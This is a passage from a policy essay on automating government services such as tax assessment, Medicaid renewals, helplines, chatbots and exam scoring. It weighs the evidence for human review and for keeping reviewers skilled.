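The random selection matters because a risk system can only find the kinds of error it was designed to detect. A random sample can also reveal other kinds, but only if they are fairly common. If one unread return in a thousand contains a serious error, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Random checks also deter cheating, since nobody can be certain that a false claim will go unread.

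The 16 states run the tax offices, so the automated share differs between them, and in the early 2020s it was still a minority of returns. Each state should be able to estimate from the random samples how often its unread assessments are wrong, but the law does not require states to publish this. It also forbids them to reveal details of the risk system that would help people evade tax. Keeping the risk rules secret is sensible, but a single error rate would not help anyone evade tax, and without one outsiders cannot tell whether the German design works as well as it appears to.

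### The conditions for doing without review

These services have rules that leave little to judgement. Outside taxation, German administrative law allows fully automated decisions only where officials have no discretion. Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 studies in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* and found more automation where decisions were already standardised, although they examined officials' discretion and not the accuracy of the results. But a clear rule can depend on facts that nobody has recorded. The Earned Income Tax Credit, for example, is easy to calculate only once the tax agency knows which child lived with whom. According to research that Kopczuk and Pop-Eleches cite, errors about children accounted for almost 70% of the money overclaimed, and auditors thought about half of all errors were honest mistakes.

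Reliable data can also stop being enough when the rules change. From January 2027, many adults on Medicaid will have to renew every six months and show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month, or earn at least $580. Blessing's *Medicaid adults 19 to 64 in Washington and New Mexico must renew* describes how those two states will apply this. Wage records can confirm a steady job, but they don't show volunteering at a food bank. Galewitz (2026) reports in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that people in Nebraska, which introduced the requirement early, are losing coverage because of the paperwork and not because they don't work. States could make more use of the data they have. KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* counts only 15 that use verified income data from food assistance to enrol people or renew their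 coverage.

A favourable decision can harm the recipient if the government later asks for the money back. Americans who buy insurance on the public marketplaces can receive a tax credit in advance, based on the income they expect. If they don't choose a plan for the new year, the marketplace usually renews the old one. Suppose Luis's renewal gives him a credit of $450 a month, and in February he finds a better-paid job that reduces the credit he is entitled to to $300. If he doesn't report the change, he will owe $1,800 at the end of the year. Federal law used to cap such repayments for people on lower incomes, but the cap no longer applies from the 2026 tax year. An official checking Luis's renewal in the autumn could not have known about the February job. He needs a prompt to report the change, or a rule that limits what he must repay when he has been honest.

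Massachusetts generally enrolled people automatically only when their plan was free, because a premium could have left them in debt. That made an unwanted enrolment easy to reverse. A wrongful refusal is harder to reverse, because the person may fall ill before the agency corrects it. Medicaid reduces this harm by paying bills from up to three months before the application, but Commonwealth Care covered nothing until the month after enrolment. From 2027, Medicaid will cover only one month before the application for most adults who face the new work rule.

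Finally, all of these services rely on people to handle the cases that software can't. In California, the share of renewals that needed a form or other action rose from 22% to 64% within a quarter. A state that had cut its staff to match the lower figure would have been overwhelmed. Many states were already struggling in early 2026. Georgetown CCF reports that in 13 of them callers gave up on more than one call in five, and that the average wait in Hawaii was 193 minutes. An agency that automates most of its work should therefore keep enough staff for years when many more cases need a person, even though those staff will look idle at other times.

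### Software for approvals, officials for refusals

One compromise is to let software approve claims but require an official to confirm every refusal. People with simple, valid claims would get their money quickly, and nobody would lose a benefit before an official had looked at their file. The federal rule on Medicaid data partly follows this approach, since coverage can be renewed, but not ended, on the basis of data alone.

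The obvious cost is overpayment. Suppose software approves 7,000 claims worth $3,000 a year each, and reviewing each claim would take 15 minutes at $50 an hour. As in the earlier example, reviewers would correct 40% of wrong results and make 1% of right ones wrong.

| | 4% of approvals are wrong | 1% of approvals are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals | 280 | 70 |
| Wrong approvals that reviewers stop | 112 | 28 |
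| First-year payments avoided on those claims | $336,000 | $84,000 |
| Cost of the review | $87,500 | $87,500 |
| Entitled people whom reviewers refuse by mistake | 67 | 69 |

If 4% of approvals are wrong, dropping human review loses the government far more money than it saves. At 1%, the review costs more than it saves, and it harms more eligible people than it catches ineligible ones. Whether automatic approval makes sense therefore depends on the error rate, which the agency has to measure, and on the size of the payment. An agency might reasonably use software to approve a $200 heating supplement and have an official read a claim for $30,000 a year.

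Fraud can greatly increase the losses from automatic approval. During the pandemic, American states rushed to pay unemployment claims, and one federal programme at first accepted applicants' word that they had lost income. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters had taken $100 billion to $135 billion from unemployment insurance. Few programmes attract fraud on that scale, but any agency that approves claims automatically needs to check identities and, as Germany does, have staff review a random sample of approvals.

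The compromise also depends on what counts as a refusal. If Margaret, the older woman in the aged care example, is granted a lower level of care than she needs, the decision is formally an approval. So is a decision to pay a benefit at too low a rate. Suspending a payment because someone didn't reply may count as neither an approval nor a refusal. If the rule covered only outright refusals, it would miss many of the people automation has harmed.

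Reviewing procedural closures as well would create a lot of work, but perhaps less than agencies fear. About 855,000 people lost Medicaid for procedural reasons at their May 2026 renewal. At 15 minutes each, reviewing these cases would take about 214,000 hours, a month's work for about 1,400 full-time staff nationwide. But the file often won't show whether someone still qualifies, and if officials spent an hour phoning each person, the work would take about 5,700 staff.

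If an agency doesn't hire those people, the refusals will pile up. CMS reports that in May 2026 states decided 72% of Medicaid applications within a week, while 5% took more than 45 days, the legal limit for most applications. Applicants who are still waiting have no coverage. The agency can keep paying people who already receive a benefit until an official has decided. New applicants would need a provisional payment, and the agency would have to promise not to reclaim it from those who had told the truth.

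## Whether the findings carry over to present AI systems

Most of the software in the cases so far was rule-based or used fairly simple statistical models. Governments now also use software that can handle ordinary speech and writing. Software has recently taken over work from people on Social Security's phone line, Canada's tax helpline and the Texas school exams, and auditors or journalists have published figures on each.

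### Social Security's phone line

In fiscal year 2025, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) reduced its staff and gave much more of the work on its national phone line to an automated agent that converses with callers and answers 74 common questions. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before.

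The auditors concluded that the Social Security Administration's published phone statistics were accurate and that the service had improved. The agency advertised this result in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). The audit also supports the critics' reply, in Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), that callers wait longer than the main statistic indicates.

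| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees available for the line | 4,672 | 4,518 | 4,899 |
| Published average wait | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average wait of callers who stayed on hold | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

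Waits were shorter at the end of the year by every measure. But the published figure counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes, and 72% of the callers who reached an employee that year did so through a callback. If the proportion was the same in September, the average caller waited about 50 minutes to speak to someone, rather than the published 7. Waiting for a callback is less unpleasant than holding, but callers who miss three attempts lose their place, and the agency cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of the day. The wait statistics also exclude about 25 million calls that ended without service.

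The auditors attribute the shorter waits to the new phone system and the reassignment of staff, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. Between January and June the number of employees on the line fell by 10%, yet the published wait fell from 30 minutes to 13. Some of that improvement probably came from the end of a surge in calls about a new benefits law. The agency also turned away many callers in March, when the busy rate was 29%, and those callers don't count towards the average wait. In July the agency assigned about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones, and the published wait fell to 7.5 minutes within a month. Employees can't serve office visitors on the days they answer phones. Managers saw no major problems in the offices, but the auditors did not check this.

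Employees seem to have helped fewer callers in 2025 than in 2024. The agency served 68 million callers in 2025, 65% more than the year before, which implies about 41 million in 2024. Subtracting automated calls leaves roughly 37.5 million helped by employees in 2024 and 33 million in 2025. The comparison is rough because the 2024 figures are unaudited and come from a different phone system. Automation apparently accounts for the whole increase, but nobody has published how often its answers were right. In the agency's survey, 87% said their problem was solved on the first contact, but only people who spoke with an employee can take the survey.

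### Canada's tax helpline and its chatbot

For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested the agency's answers. Auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025 and asked general tax questions. They also checked 153 recordings of real calls.

| Share of answers that were accurate | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
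| Auditors' own general questions | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| General questions in recorded calls | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Questions about the caller's own account, in recorded calls | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The first two rows differ partly because the auditors asked only about tax, while real callers with general questions may just want the address of another office. Only about a fifth of calls are general, so each figure in the second row is probably based on around ten calls. Staff did much better on questions about a caller's own account, except for business taxes. The Canada Revenue Agency told Parliament in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) that its own reviews found account-specific calls to be 94% accurate and that the Auditor General had confirmed this. Her figures confirm it for individuals and benefits but not for businesses.

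The auditors also put six tax questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which answered two correctly. Publicly available AI tools answered five. Six questions are far too few to rank the tools, because a gap this large would appear about a quarter of the time even if they were equally good. The test is also out of date, because Charlie was then a rule-based chatbot, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains, and the agency released a generative version in November 2025. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), relaying the National Post, adds that the agency claims the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before the release but can't confirm its accuracy in use.

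Meanwhile it had become very hard to reach a person. In 2022–23 the agency had 7,782 agents, who answered 70% of calls within 15 minutes. By 2024–25 it had 4,547, who answered 18% that quickly. The agency also sent 8.6 million calls to self-service that year without offering the caller an agent. Staffing was only part of the cause, since calls rose by 30% between 2023–24 and 2024–25, and in 2019–20 only 3,517 agents had answered 43% of calls within 15 minutes. In September 2025 the agency kept 850 agents whose contracts were about to end and said it would rehire about 400 more. The share of calls it answered rose from 37% in early summer to 70% in mid-September, although other measures and the season may have contributed.

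### Machine scoring of school exams in Texas

Texas has used software since December 2023 to score most written answers in its school exams, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). The software was trained on about 3,000 answers to imitate human scorers, and is not a chatbot. People also score at least a quarter of the answers, and the Texas Education Agency uses their scores to monitor the software. The state needed fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, after hiring about 6,000 in 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). The agency later told The Austin Chronicle that it had cut hiring by almost 10,000 from about 15,000, saving some $9.8 million, so the two counts must use different definitions.

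A school district or parent can ask for a person to rescore an exam. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that districts had submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for rescoring by late July 2025, and that 28% of those scores changed. In Dallas, scores rose on 35% of 5,420 tests, and seven students at one high school moved from failing English to passing.

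These figures are weak evidence of how often the engine is wrong. Districts choose the tests most likely to improve, because they pay $50 for each score that stays the same. The agency also never lowers a score on review. If two equally careful human scorers disagreed on 40% of essays, and the second gave the higher score in half of those cases, the agency would raise 20% of the scores and lower none. State officials also say that people had originally scored some of the rescored answers. A fair comparison would rescore random samples of machine-scored and human-scored essays, and let scores fall as well as rise.

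A Texas court accepted much the same reasoning in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued over the exams. Its chief justice wrote that rescoring can show whether a machine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". Ordinary disagreement is a less convincing explanation for the changes in the youngest pupils' scores. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring, 85% gained points, nearly 40% of them at least four on a ten-point scale.

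Texas has since restored some human review. Since December 2025, under the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, people have rescored the long written answers of students just short of the next level, almost two years before a new state law requires it. A small scoring error matters most for these students, and their families no longer have to request a rescore. In a larger revision in 2026, the state raised about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exam scores. Texas Public Radio (2026) reports that the engine had graded none of the answers involved, so this revision is not evidence against it.

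### The argument in four premises

None of these three services compares a current language model with the people it replaced, so the case against removing staff still leans on the older evidence. The inference has four premises:

1. Removing people caused the decline in the older services.
2. Agencies are now removing the same kinds of help and checking.
3. The new systems go wrong in similar ways.
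4. Agencies are no better than before at noticing errors and correcting them.

The argument depends on all four premises being true. Someone who was 80% sure of each, and thought them unrelated, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. But if the premises are only partly true, the older findings would still be a warning, even though their numbers would no longer apply.

### Whether removing people caused the decline

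One objection to the first premise is that the worst cases combined several failures. Indiana lost its caseworkers, changed contractors and mislaid its paperwork at the same time, and Canada's helpline lost agents while calls were rising.

The Social Security office closures are good evidence on much of this question for human support, because fewer people received disability benefits even though the rules and the examiners stayed the same. The extra enrolment step in Massachusetts had a similar effect, but that study also shows that good software can remove the need for help.

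The evidence is weaker for removing human review than for withdrawing help from claimants. Neither Michigan's fraud findings nor the British child benefit suspensions isolates the effect of removing review, and experiments show that reviewers can make accurate software's results worse. An agency can therefore be fairly confident that it will lose some entitled claimants if it withdraws help, but it would have to measure the effect of removing review.

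### What agencies are removing now

Defenders of the new systems can object to the second premise on the grounds that Indiana replaced caseworkers with overloaded call centres, while today's agencies replace staff with software that answers immediately at any hour. They can also point out that the staff were not very good. In 2025, a caller with a general question about her own taxes might well have got a better answer from a public chatbot than from the Canadian helpline.

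But the chatbot replaces only some of what the helpline did. About 80% of the Canadian calls concern the caller's own account, and Charlie can't help with those because it gives only general information. The generative version draws on more web pages, but they are all public. Ana could use it to find out what counts as an ongoing expense, but not why the agency thinks she is still earning wages. The agency could therefore sensibly use a well-tested chatbot for general questions, which its staff handle worst, and keep enough staff to answer questions about accounts. Cutting agents before the chatbot has reduced the number of calls is premature withdrawal.

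Automation also creates work for the helpline. In the recorded calls on individual taxes and benefits, 45% of the account-specific questions were about the agency's online portal. The agency expects to avoid about 300,000 calls a year by letting people who are locked out register again online, which doesn't require AI.

Officials disagree about human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports on a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, where Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only with minimal privileges, sound risk management and continuous network monitoring. He was talking about agents on the department's computer systems and did not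 mention decisions about food assistance. Another speaker, from Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop.

Rojas said that cuts had left too few people to check the agents. He did not claim that the agents had become accurate enough to work unchecked. Britain's tax authority had much the same reason for moving its check on pay. When an agency removes reviewers because it can't afford them, the decision doesn't show whether it still needs them.

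The Department of Veterans Affairs has taken the opposite position. Its officials said in July 2026 that AI would not replace the people who process veterans' claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Democrats in Congress were worried about staffing levels, and Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some employees had reported incorrect information from the department's claims tools. Her account is second-hand and includes no error rate. But the department could keep its promise and still employ fewer processors, and tools that make mistakes give the remaining processors more to check. The second premise is therefore true of only some agencies, and it is better supported for helplines than for the review of individual decisions.

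### How language models go wrong

The most serious objection is to the third premise. Many of the people in the older cases suffered because their circumstances did not fit the form. Robodebt's software could not account for Daniel losing his job halfway through the year. The aged care algorithm cannot account for Margaret's daughter moving abroad unless the questionnaire asks about it. A language model can read a letter that mentions either fact and request proof. It could also sort the kind of backlog that made Indiana's system fail. If agencies used the models this way, some of the older failures should become less common.

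Tests on public-service work support this up to a point. In the Canadian auditors' small trial, the public AI tools did better than scripted Charlie. In Colorado, a small model drafted useful questions for unemployment claimants, though officials still improved them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency suspected it was staying involved with some families longer than necessary. When it takes on a family, a caseworker writes a plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers asked the model to find later notes relevant to those goals, and labelled the same notes by hand to check its work.

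The model could help workers see whether a case was progressing or had departed from the plan. It did not detect developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which were the ones staff most wanted help with. This resembles the older pattern, since the software did the routine part and missed the exceptions. Moon and her colleagues conclude that language models cannot and should not replace the judgement of front-line workers. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, at a single agency.

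Language models have improved quickly since then. The Library of Congress's director of digital strategy told the same Washington conference that many AI tools had improved dramatically within a year. But an agency doesn't automatically benefit from these improvements. The child welfare study and the Colorado trial each used a model that could run locally because the data were sensitive. An agency under the same restriction may be using a model well behind the best available, so it has to test the model it will run.

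Better models also won't help much when the error comes from elsewhere. If an employer's wage report is wrong, a model that relies on it will refuse Ana just as an older system would, and may write a more persuasive refusal letter. An assistant could avoid this by asking her about the wages before the decision, but only if the agency designed the process that way and let her answer change the result.

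Present AI systems fail in some new ways. A rule-based chatbot that doesn't understand a question usually says so or gives an irrelevant reply, which the user can recognise. A language model may give a clear, polite and wrong answer that Ana has no reason to doubt. Human staff do this too, as the Canadian test calls show, so a fair comparison should cover the error rates of both staff and language models, how serious the errors are, and whether anyone later corrects them.

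An agency can reduce the random errors that make a model's answers vary by asking it several times and taking the most common answer. For a yes-or-no question, if each run is wrong 20% of the time and the errors are unrelated, the majority of three runs is wrong in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases.

Voting among versions does not remove errors that the model makes every time. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions gave the same answer on 191 questions where the human coders gave a different one. These questions accounted for at least half of each version's apparent errors, and no vote among the versions would have removed them. The same could happen if a model consistently misread a benefit rule.

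A Canadian helpline agent answered roughly 2,000 calls in 2024–25. An agent who misunderstood a rule could therefore mislead only some of those callers, while a chatbot with the same misunderstanding misleads everyone who asks about that rule.

The third premise is therefore about half right. Language models should make fewer of the mistakes that come from rigid forms and unread documents. They still depend on the agency's data, and they can repeat an error just as widely as the older systems did. Nobody can infer from the error rates in Michigan or Australia whether a language model's error rate would be high or low.

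### Noticing and correcting errors

There are reasons to expect agencies to do better on the fourth premise now. Software keeps a record of every answer, so an agency that finds a mistake could search for everyone who received it, which is hardly possible with a misinformed clerk. Social Security says it routinely reviews transcripts of automated calls. Texas compares its engine with human scorers throughout the scoring period. Officials say that if the two differ too much, they stop, reprogram the engine and rescore the affected answers. The state's own annual review also found the roughly 27,000 exams whose scores it raised in 2026.

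An agency can build such checks, as Texas did, but they may achieve little, as in Canada. Canada's tax agency reviewed more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25, up from almost 20,000 the year before. Its evaluators rated every business tax call in the auditors' sample as accurate and complete, but the auditors found that 90% were accurate and only 50% complete. In one case, an evaluator assessed a single answer and marked the call as accurate, although the other answers were wrong. In another, the agency found an error and never told the caller. The agency spent over 130,000 hours on these evaluations, which led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training.

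Accuracy and completeness counted for 9% of an agent's performance score, compared with 45% for keeping to the schedule and finishing calls quickly. Scoring a chatbot the same way would reward quick wrong answers. The agency said in October 2025 that it was automating part of its quality assessment, which could increase the number of calls it checks. Whether this catches more mistakes depends on whether someone compares the automated assessments with careful human ones.

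David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, raised a similar worry about the exam engine, telling the Austin Chronicle that monitoring tends to lapse because "people stop checking". He did not regard the rescoring results as proof that the engine was lowering scores. On the present evidence, agencies have better means of finding errors than they had during Robodebt, but many don't use them, and the fourth premise mostly holds.

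### Reviewers who no longer practise

An agency that removes its reviewers may not be able to bring them back quickly if the service gets worse. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain one reason with a mathematical model. In the model, an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Their skill fades without practice and training, which cost money. The organisation knows that the checker sometimes fails, and it chooses how much skill to maintain.

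The model adds up three sources of evidence: what an untrained person would notice, what skill contributes and what the checker contributes. The square root of the total is *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct work. If staff wrongly flag 5% of correct cases, they detect a share of errors equal to

Φ(*d′* − 1.645),

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The untrained contribution is 0.25. The table gives the results for three checkers after a long period in which they have worked well.

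| Checker's contribution | Skill the organisation keeps | Errors detected with the checker | When the checker first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker keeps very little skill because skill adds almost nothing while the checker works. Keeping 5.12 units of skill instead of 0.48 would raise the share of errors its staff detect from 99.3% to 99.9% with the checker working, but from 21.5% to 75.0% if the checker failed.

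Letting the skill go can be a reasonable choice in the model. Over a long history of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% on average, compared with 23.0% for the other. A benefits agency might reasonably accept that trade-off if failures were short and it could safely delay decisions until they ended, but not if people lost their income in the meantime.

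All of these percentages are simulated. The model also assumes that the organisation knows when its checker has failed and starts to rebuild at once, but in several of the older cases officials took months or years to notice a problem.

Gan and Gan also cite empirical evidence from medicine and aviation. In a study of colonoscopies at several centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is consistent with lost skill, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed. Tests of airline pilots have linked recent practice to better manual flying. Gan and Gan say that none of this evidence isolates the mechanism in their model, and it does not concern benefits officials. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and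 Passi (2026) go further and argue that extended use of AI erodes the abilities needed to oversee it. Theirs is a position paper that reviews other people's studies and reports no new measurements.

### Staff who leave and comparisons that stop

Laying off reviewers goes further than letting them get out of practice. Gan and Gan include a calculation that applies here too. Suppose an agency would need 100 trained officials if it had to review claims by hand again, new recruits take 12 months to train, and 3% of trained staff leave each month. To still have 100 in the twelfth month, it must start with

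100 / 0.97¹¹ ≈ 140.

The figures are invented, but the point applies to any agency whose recruits need long training. A plan to hire people when trouble starts does not help claimants whose cases come up before the recruits are ready. Canada's tax agency could act within weeks because it extended the contracts of current agents and recalled former ones. A year or two later, many of these agents would probably have found other jobs, and the rules would have changed.

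An agency that stops deciding cases by hand also loses its means of judging the software. Texas can check whether its engine's scores still match human scores because people score at least a quarter of the answers. If it dropped that sample to save more money, it would have no current human scores to compare with the engine's when the questions or the pupils' writing changed. It could hire scorers later for a special study, but they would need training, and those who learned the job by reading the engine's scores might reproduce its scoring patterns.

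Agencies could keep some of this capacity by adapting a rule from nuclear power. American reactor operators keep their licences active only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. A benefits agency could have each reviewer decide a few randomly chosen claims every week without seeing the software's result. This would keep reviewers in practice and give the agency a regular supply of human decisions to compare with the software's.
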